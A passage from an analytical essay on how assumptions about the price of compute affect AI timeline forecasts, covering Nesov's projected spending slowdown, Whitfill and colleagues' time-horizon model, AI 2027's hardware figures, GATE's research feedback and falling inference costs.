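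Underestimating algorithmic progress caused the largest error in Cotra's forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later model by Tom Davidson, which shared many of her assumptions. Both forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6× a year, while Epoch AI's data implied 10.7×. Algorithms improved 200% a year instead of the expected 30%, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in doublings. Longer training runs explain much of the rest. The forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close to the actual figures.

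The forecasts of 2050, 2067 and 2090 are now out of date. Crox found that Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 with Epoch AI's growth rates, and most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Spending will also reach Cotra's ceiling around 2030 if it keeps growing 3.5× a year from the cost of Grok 4. The price of compute therefore has too little time to dominate a forecast of 2030, but a forecast for the 2040s depends on it more.

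Later models also stopped treating the price trend as independent of AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE kept Cotra's way of estimating the compute requirement but let AI systems take over part of hardware and software research, so better AI can speed up the fall in the price of compute. A forecaster who puts a constant halving time into one of these models removes that feedback, and will get a later date if AI does help design better chips.

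## What the assumption does to forecasts for the next few years

The price of compute matters so much in Cotra's forecast because spending eventually reaches a ceiling. It matters much less in forecasts for the next few years, as long as AI developers keep raising their budgets at the current pace. But several forecasters expect budget growth to slow before 2030, so even a short-term forecast can come to depend on the price.

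### When budgets stop growing

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) compared the largest training clusters of three different years to estimate how sharp that change would be. The last cluster was still only planned when he wrote.

| Year | Cluster | Total 16-bit speed, FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, used for GPT-4 | 7.2×10^18 | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 1×10^20 | $4–5 billion |
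| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's Abilene site | 1.1×10^21 | $22–28 billion |

The speed of these clusters grows about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55× a year. Nesov put the full cost of a cluster, including servers and networking, at about $45,000 per H100 and $55,000 per Blackwell chip. A Blackwell chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so compute per dollar grew about 1.4× a year, and the rest of the growth came from higher spending.

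At that pace a training cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought nobody would pay unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, compute can grow only as fast as compute per dollar, so growth falls from 3.55× a year to 1.4×. The compute in a training cluster would grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

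The table shows how long 2,000-fold growth takes at several rates of improvement in compute per dollar. The lowest and highest rates are the extremes found in the chip-price studies. The middle column assumes spending grows 2.5× a year, as Nesov's figures imply.

| Growth in compute per dollar | Wait while spending grows 2.5× a year | Wait after spending stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 years | Forever |
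| 1.26× a year | 6.6 years | 33 years |
| 1.4× a year | 6.1 years | 23 years |
| 1.69× a year | 5.3 years | 14 years |

While budgets grow, switching between the chip-price studies' rates moves a forecast date by little more than a year at most. A forecaster could use any of these rates and not notice a mistake until spending levelled off.

One reader argued that Nesov's projected slowdown was too severe. The reader expected chip output to grow 1.3× a year in the long run and chip efficiency 1.2×, or 1.56× combined, so the second 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. The reader suspected that part of the gap came from profit margins, which should shrink when demand stops growing so fast. Nesov answered that margins make up at most 60% of a cluster's cost, so removing them would save less than three years.

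Another reader expected compute per dollar to improve unusually fast until 2030, because Nvidia's margins would fall and heavy spending on chip research would pay off. They also thought progress in AI would lag behind compute, so a slowdown in 2029 would not become obvious until 2031 or 2032.

Developers could also run out of chips to buy. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about 4× a year and the world's about 3×. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's growth stayed the same, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's total.

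To keep compute growing 4× a year after that, the whole industry would have to increase its spending 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3) if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI assumes, or 4× a year if the price of compute stays fixed. Starting from about $1 trillion a year, neither is possible without extraordinary economic growth, so a falling price would not prevent the slowdown.

Over a single year, the arrival of a new chip generation matters more than the trend in cost-effectiveness. The largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% in 2025. With the trend's 30% gain in cost-effectiveness, they would have added 2.2× as much new compute as in 2024, but they added 2.7×, partly because of the switch to Blackwell. Forecasts based on the smooth trend therefore underestimated 2025, and extending the 2025 figure will overestimate any year without a similar switch.

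### A slowdown in compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how slower growth in compute would affect AI's abilities. It measured ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that time horizons on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

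Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research on algorithms:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ (compute used for experiments)^λ ÷ (algorithmic efficiency)^β

More experiments speed up research, while past progress slows it down because good ideas become harder to find. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles into growing λ/β times as fast. Training and experiments each get a steady share of a developer's research compute, so the equations combine into one rule:

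growth of time horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Here *e* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Since time horizons and compute have both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *e* is constant. If so, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

They estimate *e* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Multiplying 0.45 by (1 + 0.95) gives 0.88, so doubling compute slightly less than doubles the time horizon. This fits OpenAI's record, in which compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

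Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *e* is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line. After each family and benchmark was given its own starting level, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because large and small models were trained on the same amount of data. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence, and they estimated many of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them.

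The most debatable assumption is in the second equation, which includes compute for experiments but no researchers. Adding AI researchers would therefore not speed up progress in the model, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human staff, whose numbers have grown 1.6× a year at OpenAI. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix covers only human researchers, so it gives little evidence about what happens if AI does the research.

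The forecast starts with an estimate of OpenAI's spending on research compute, based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data and excluding the cost of serving customers. It uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, then assumes spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

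Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend in compute continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins. An 80% success rate on month-long tasks would come seven years late. If *e* also falls as models grow, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest, even a 50% success rate on week-long tasks would come seven years late instead of two.

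### How the study turns dollars into compute

OpenAI's projections are in dollars, so a compute forecast based on them depends on an assumption about the price of compute. Whitfill and colleagues convert past spending into FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what it paid and how busy it kept them. For future years, they assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Their public web tool applies this fixed rate to any spending path a user enters.

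An error in the starting level of FLOP per dollar does no harm, because the rule uses only growth rates. An error in the rate matters, and it matters more after the slowdown. In doublings per year:

future growth of time horizon ÷ past growth = (future spending + future FLOP per dollar) ÷ (past spending + past FLOP per dollar)

Suppose research compute doubled every seven months, or 1.71 times a year, with 0.5 of those doublings coming from FLOP per dollar and 1.21 from spending. Spending growth then slows to 20% a year, or 0.26 doublings. These are round numbers for illustration, and they give the following doubling times:

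| FLOP per dollar after the slowdown | Doublings of compute a year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.41× a year | 0.76 | 16 months |
| Slows to 1.2× a year | 0.53 | 23 months |
| Stops improving | 0.26 | 46 months |

In the first row, cheaper compute accounts for two-thirds of the remaining progress, up from less than a third before the slowdown. The study's later dates therefore depend on a hardware trend that its readers may hardly notice. If FLOP per dollar had grown only 1.2× a year all along, the errors in the past and future rates would partly cancel, and the doubling time would be 20 months instead of 23.

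OpenAI also rents most of its compute. Higher rents in 2026 reduced the FLOP it could buy per dollar, so its actual rate can fall below the trend for a while even as chips improve.

### What happened to time horizons in 2026

Time horizons have grown much faster than the study expected. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have reached about seven hours.

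A month of work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. The date when models reach it depends on how quickly time horizons keep doubling:

| Doubling time from November 2026 | Month-long tasks at 50% |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 |
| 7 months | Mid-2028 |
| 30 months | Mid-2033 |

Progress would now have to become about eight times slower almost immediately for the study's date of 2033 to be right. Even the 2029 date, which assumed no slowdown in compute, looks too late.

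Measurement error is unlikely to make either date right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons themselves were less certain. One plausible error would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months at the current pace. METR may also have used stronger humans to time the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but the reanalysis had no data to test this.

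Faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change. If each doubling of compute still came with about one doubling of the time horizon, compute would have to be growing 10× a year. OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending has also grown about 4× a year, which implies that its compute grew less than 6× a year if the price of compute fell at the usual rate. Each doubling of compute now comes with well over one doubling of the time horizon, so the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues projected forward has changed.

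Reinforcement learning is one likely reason. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, puts growth at about 10× a year, up from about 3× before 2024. The essay predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been raising reinforcement learning's share of compute and cannot keep doing so once that share is large. The November figures show no slowdown yet. METR's update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, so the faster pace is recent.

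The other likely reason is that AI is contributing to research, which bears directly on the study's main assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

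In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the finding as proof that extra research labour can roughly double the pace without running into a shortage of compute. In his view, this rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. A bottleneck could still appear later, and some better algorithms may work only in larger training runs, which would tie software progress to growth in compute.

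The 2026 data therefore undermine the study's fixed ratio between compute and time horizons, but they can't be used to test its account of a slowdown that begins in 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months until the start of 2028, they will reach about two months of work, and a slowdown would then delay only tasks longer than that. It could still delay those tasks by years, because AI systems that do research also run on chips and need compute for their experiments.

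### Hardware in AI 2027 and later forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI that automates its own development and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, supplied its hardware figures. He started from chips instead of dollars:

1. Performance per unit of chip area grows 1.35× a year.
2. The total area of AI chips produced grows 1.65× a year, limited mainly by packaging and memory.
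3. Together these make the world's AI compute grow about 2.25× a year.
4. The leading company's share grows about 1.5× a year, so its compute grows 3.4× a year.

Dean uses price only afterwards, to work out what the leading company would pay. He divides 3.4× by a 1.5× yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar and reports that spending grows 2.4× a year. But 3.4 ÷ 1.5 is 2.3, and the 2.4× fits the 1.4× improvement he gives in a note. There he expects FLOP per dollar to improve only 1.2× in 2027, because companies would be competing fiercely for chips.

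Changing the assumed price of compute wouldn't directly move any date in the scenario, but it would affect whether anyone could afford the compute. Dean projects that the leading company's compute bill will rise from $6 billion in 2024 to $100 billion in 2027, when its revenue will be $140 billion. If the price per unit of compute stayed fixed, the bill would grow 3.4× a year and reach about $236 billion in 2027. The company would then have to borrow or raise nearly $100 billion that year, even if it spent all its revenue on compute.

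Dean's near-term forecasts have held up well. He expected the world to have the equivalent of 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million, of which roughly 16 million were running. He projected that the leading company would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, which is what OpenAI reportedly spent. His projection of $40 billion for 2026 is somewhat below the $50 billion OpenAI plans to spend.

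He overestimated Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, which performs 4×10^15 16-bit operations a second rather than the 6×10^15 he expected. From the H100 to Rubin, speed per unit of chip area has grown about 19% a year, well below the 35% he expected. He relied on Rubin for much of the compute supply in 2027, so this error matters more for that year than for 2026, though gains at lower precision could make up for it.

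Dean expects a shortage of wafers to slow growth in chip output from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year after 2027. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects a similar slowdown, mainly because of limited supplies of the machines that print the finest circuits. It shows growth in global AI compute falling from 3.4× a year in the past to about 2.2× now and 1.25× by 2031. But even if chip output stayed level, compute would grow faster than 1.25× a year if each chip improved at Dean's rate. The forecast must therefore assume slower progress in chip design or measure compute in gigawatts, the unit it uses for its total.

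*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, replaces the *AI 2027* team's earlier forecasting model. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. It then projects compute, human labour and AI's contribution to research.

With median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder, a similar milestone, in December 2031. The old model had predicted January 2027. The team broke down the five-year difference:

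| Change to the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can automate all coding | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in compute and human labour | About 1 year later |
| Research on software also needs compute for experiments | About 1 year later |
| Other inputs, mainly for time horizons | About 1 year later |

This is the closest these forecasts come to a published estimate of their sensitivity to hardware. It combines compute with labour and doesn't separate price from spending, so the price of compute alone must account for less than a year. The effect is smaller than the four-year delay that Whitfill and colleagues found, partly because most progress in the new model's simulations comes from software.

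Slower growth in compute also widens the forecast. AI Futures Project, which publishes the model, notes that the projected growth in compute and labour slows in later years. If the milestone doesn't arrive while growth is fast, each remaining step takes longer, which spreads the later half of the distribution over many more years.

Forecast dates have since changed more because of evidence about AI's abilities than because of any hardware input. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. The update lists no change to the price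 of compute.

Other forecasters avoid the question by extending recent growth in compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures model by making fewer assumptions. Its median for automating over 99% of AI research is late 2032 if compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Compute growth depends on both spending and price, so the date would be later if spending slowed and nothing else made up for it.

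| Forecast | Growth in compute | Growth in compute per dollar | After the boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov | 3.55× a year for training clusters | 1.4× a year | Only compute per dollar grows |
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's past rate until about 2028 | 2018–2025 rate throughout | Spending grows at OpenAI's projected 2029–2030 rate |
| Dean | 3.4× a year for the leading company | 1.4–1.5× a year | Chip output grows about 1.25× a year |
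| Epoch AI, May 2026 | About 4× a year for OpenAI | About 1.3× a year | Leading developers grow no faster than the world's total |

These forecasters largely agree about how fast compute per dollar improves, but they disagree about how long spending can grow and how much AI progress depends on compute.

### When AI research makes chips cheaper

None of these forecasts includes the feedback loop in Davidson's takeoff model and Epoch AI's GATE, in which AI makes the price of compute fall faster. Both models divide AI software and hardware research into many tasks and include estimates of how much effective compute AI needs to perform 20% of them and all of them. Each task that AI automates adds to the research effort, which increases effective compute and lets AI automate more tasks.

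*GATE* (2025) adds economic feedback, in which AI that can do more work raises output and so leaves more to invest in AI. The model sets investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time, so it calculates spending on compute, which Cotra and Dean projected separately. With Davidson's original inputs, his model predicted artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything people can, in 2040. GATE's median inputs give 2034.

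Epoch AI bases GATE's account of progress on semi-endogenous growth theory, in which research brings advances but each advance makes the next one harder to find. Whitfill and colleagues use an equation of this kind for algorithms. For chips it would be:

growth rate of FLOP per dollar ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (FLOP per dollar)^β

Suppose chip research effort has grown 10% a year, FLOP per dollar has grown 1.4× a year, and doubling the effort initially doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1). If AI then makes research effort permanently twice what it would otherwise have been, growth in FLOP per dollar jumps from 1.4× to nearly 2× a year. About half of the extra growth is gone after four years, as the easier ideas run out. In the long run, growth returns to 1.4× a year, but a dollar buys about 12 times as much compute as it otherwise would have. To keep growth above 1.4× permanently, AI would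 have to keep increasing research effort faster than 10% a year.

The same equation implies that prices would fall more and more slowly if spending on chips and research on them both stopped growing. After ten years, FLOP per dollar would be growing only 1.19× a year. In Nesov's scenario, the second 2,000-fold increase in compute would then take about 80 years instead of 23. The example's inputs are illustrative, but progress would slow whatever their values, because a fixed rate of improvement needs a growing research effort, which either money or AI has to supply.

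Better designs also take years to become working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delays at each scale of investment:

| Investment by one developer | What the developer has to wait for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
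| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading chip factory | 4–5 years |

If AI began to automate chip research in 2028, improvements that needed a new factory would reach data centres in 2032 or 2033 at the earliest. Designs that existing factories can make would arrive sooner, though Nvidia has released new chip generations only about every two years.

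Even the fastest scenarios allow for this delay. In *AI 2027*, AI systems become better than human researchers during 2027, but Dean expects them to raise the efficiency of that year's average chip by only 9%, from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100. Most of that gain comes from companies designing their own inference chips, and the larger inventions of late 2027 are not widely used until later.

The AI Futures model leaves out automated hardware research, and Lifland corrects for this by judgement. He raised his probability that superintelligence would arrive within three years of an automated coder from 43% to 60%. One of his main reasons was that AI could speed up chip research, chip production and the wider economy. He raised his probability for under one year only from 26% to 30%, which fits the long delays in making chips.

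A forecast of when the first automated coder will arrive can reasonably use a price path that ignores AI's own research, because most of the feedback would come too late to affect the date. Ignoring that research is much less reasonable for the years after that, when AI could contribute a large share of the research and new factories would have had time to open.

### Hardware beside software

Forecasts of when AI becomes cheap enough to use depend on software even more than on hardware. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how quickly the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell, using the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated each model's cost by multiplying the number of tokens it used on a test by the price per token.

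Among models that offered a better score or a lower price than earlier ones, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on competition mathematics. It fell by a factor of 4.7 a year on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but that estimate uses only 13 data points, and its uncertainty interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

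Some of the fall could come from companies cutting their margins. To reduce that effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open models, which face stronger competition because any provider can run them. The cost of using these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by a hardware gain of 1.43× a year leaves about 3.2×, which they attribute to better algorithms. Measured in doublings, hardware accounts for a little under a quarter of the improvement for open models, and between a seventh and a fifth for all models on the science and mathematics tests.

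That share could be too small, because the hardware figure measures only FLOP per dollar. For work with long prompts, the performance of new chips has improved far more than their FLOP, and some of that gain would appear in the study as better algorithms. The correction is probably small for the short science and mathematics questions but could be large for SWE-bench, where the data are weakest.

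The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, the cost of reaching a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the hardware gain alone. They prefer the narrower group because cost-conscious buyers would choose from it, but many developers build models for speed or other abilities that these tests don't measure.

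Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose between 3× and 18× a year, depending on the benchmark, because the leading models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. These rates are rough because each is based on only five to seven record-holders. Even at 3×, a yearly hardware gain of 1.43× offsets less than a third of the increase, measured in doublings.

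Part of the measured progress came from this extra spending. GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Holding cost constant made much less difference on mathematics and programming.

Time-horizon forecasts leave out these costs. They estimate when some model can complete a task, but using that model may not make financial sense for an employer until later. Suppose the first model to complete month-long tasks costs 100 times what an employer would pay. Gundlach and colleagues found that costs fell fastest for the highest science scores and slowest for the lowest, so the table shows three possible waits. Its last column excludes a hardware gain of 1.43× a year.

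| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Wait at that rate | Wait if hardware prices are fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 31-fold (highest science scores) | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 5.3-fold (science scores overall) | 2.8 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.7-fold (lowest science scores) | 8.7 years | 26 years |

Month-long tasks would be near the limit of what AI can do, so the faster rates are the better guide at first. At those rates, assuming a fixed hardware price would add two to nine months to the forecast. Hardware prices matter far more for abilities that AI has had for some time, because software improvements there have slowed and most of the remaining savings come from cheaper chips.
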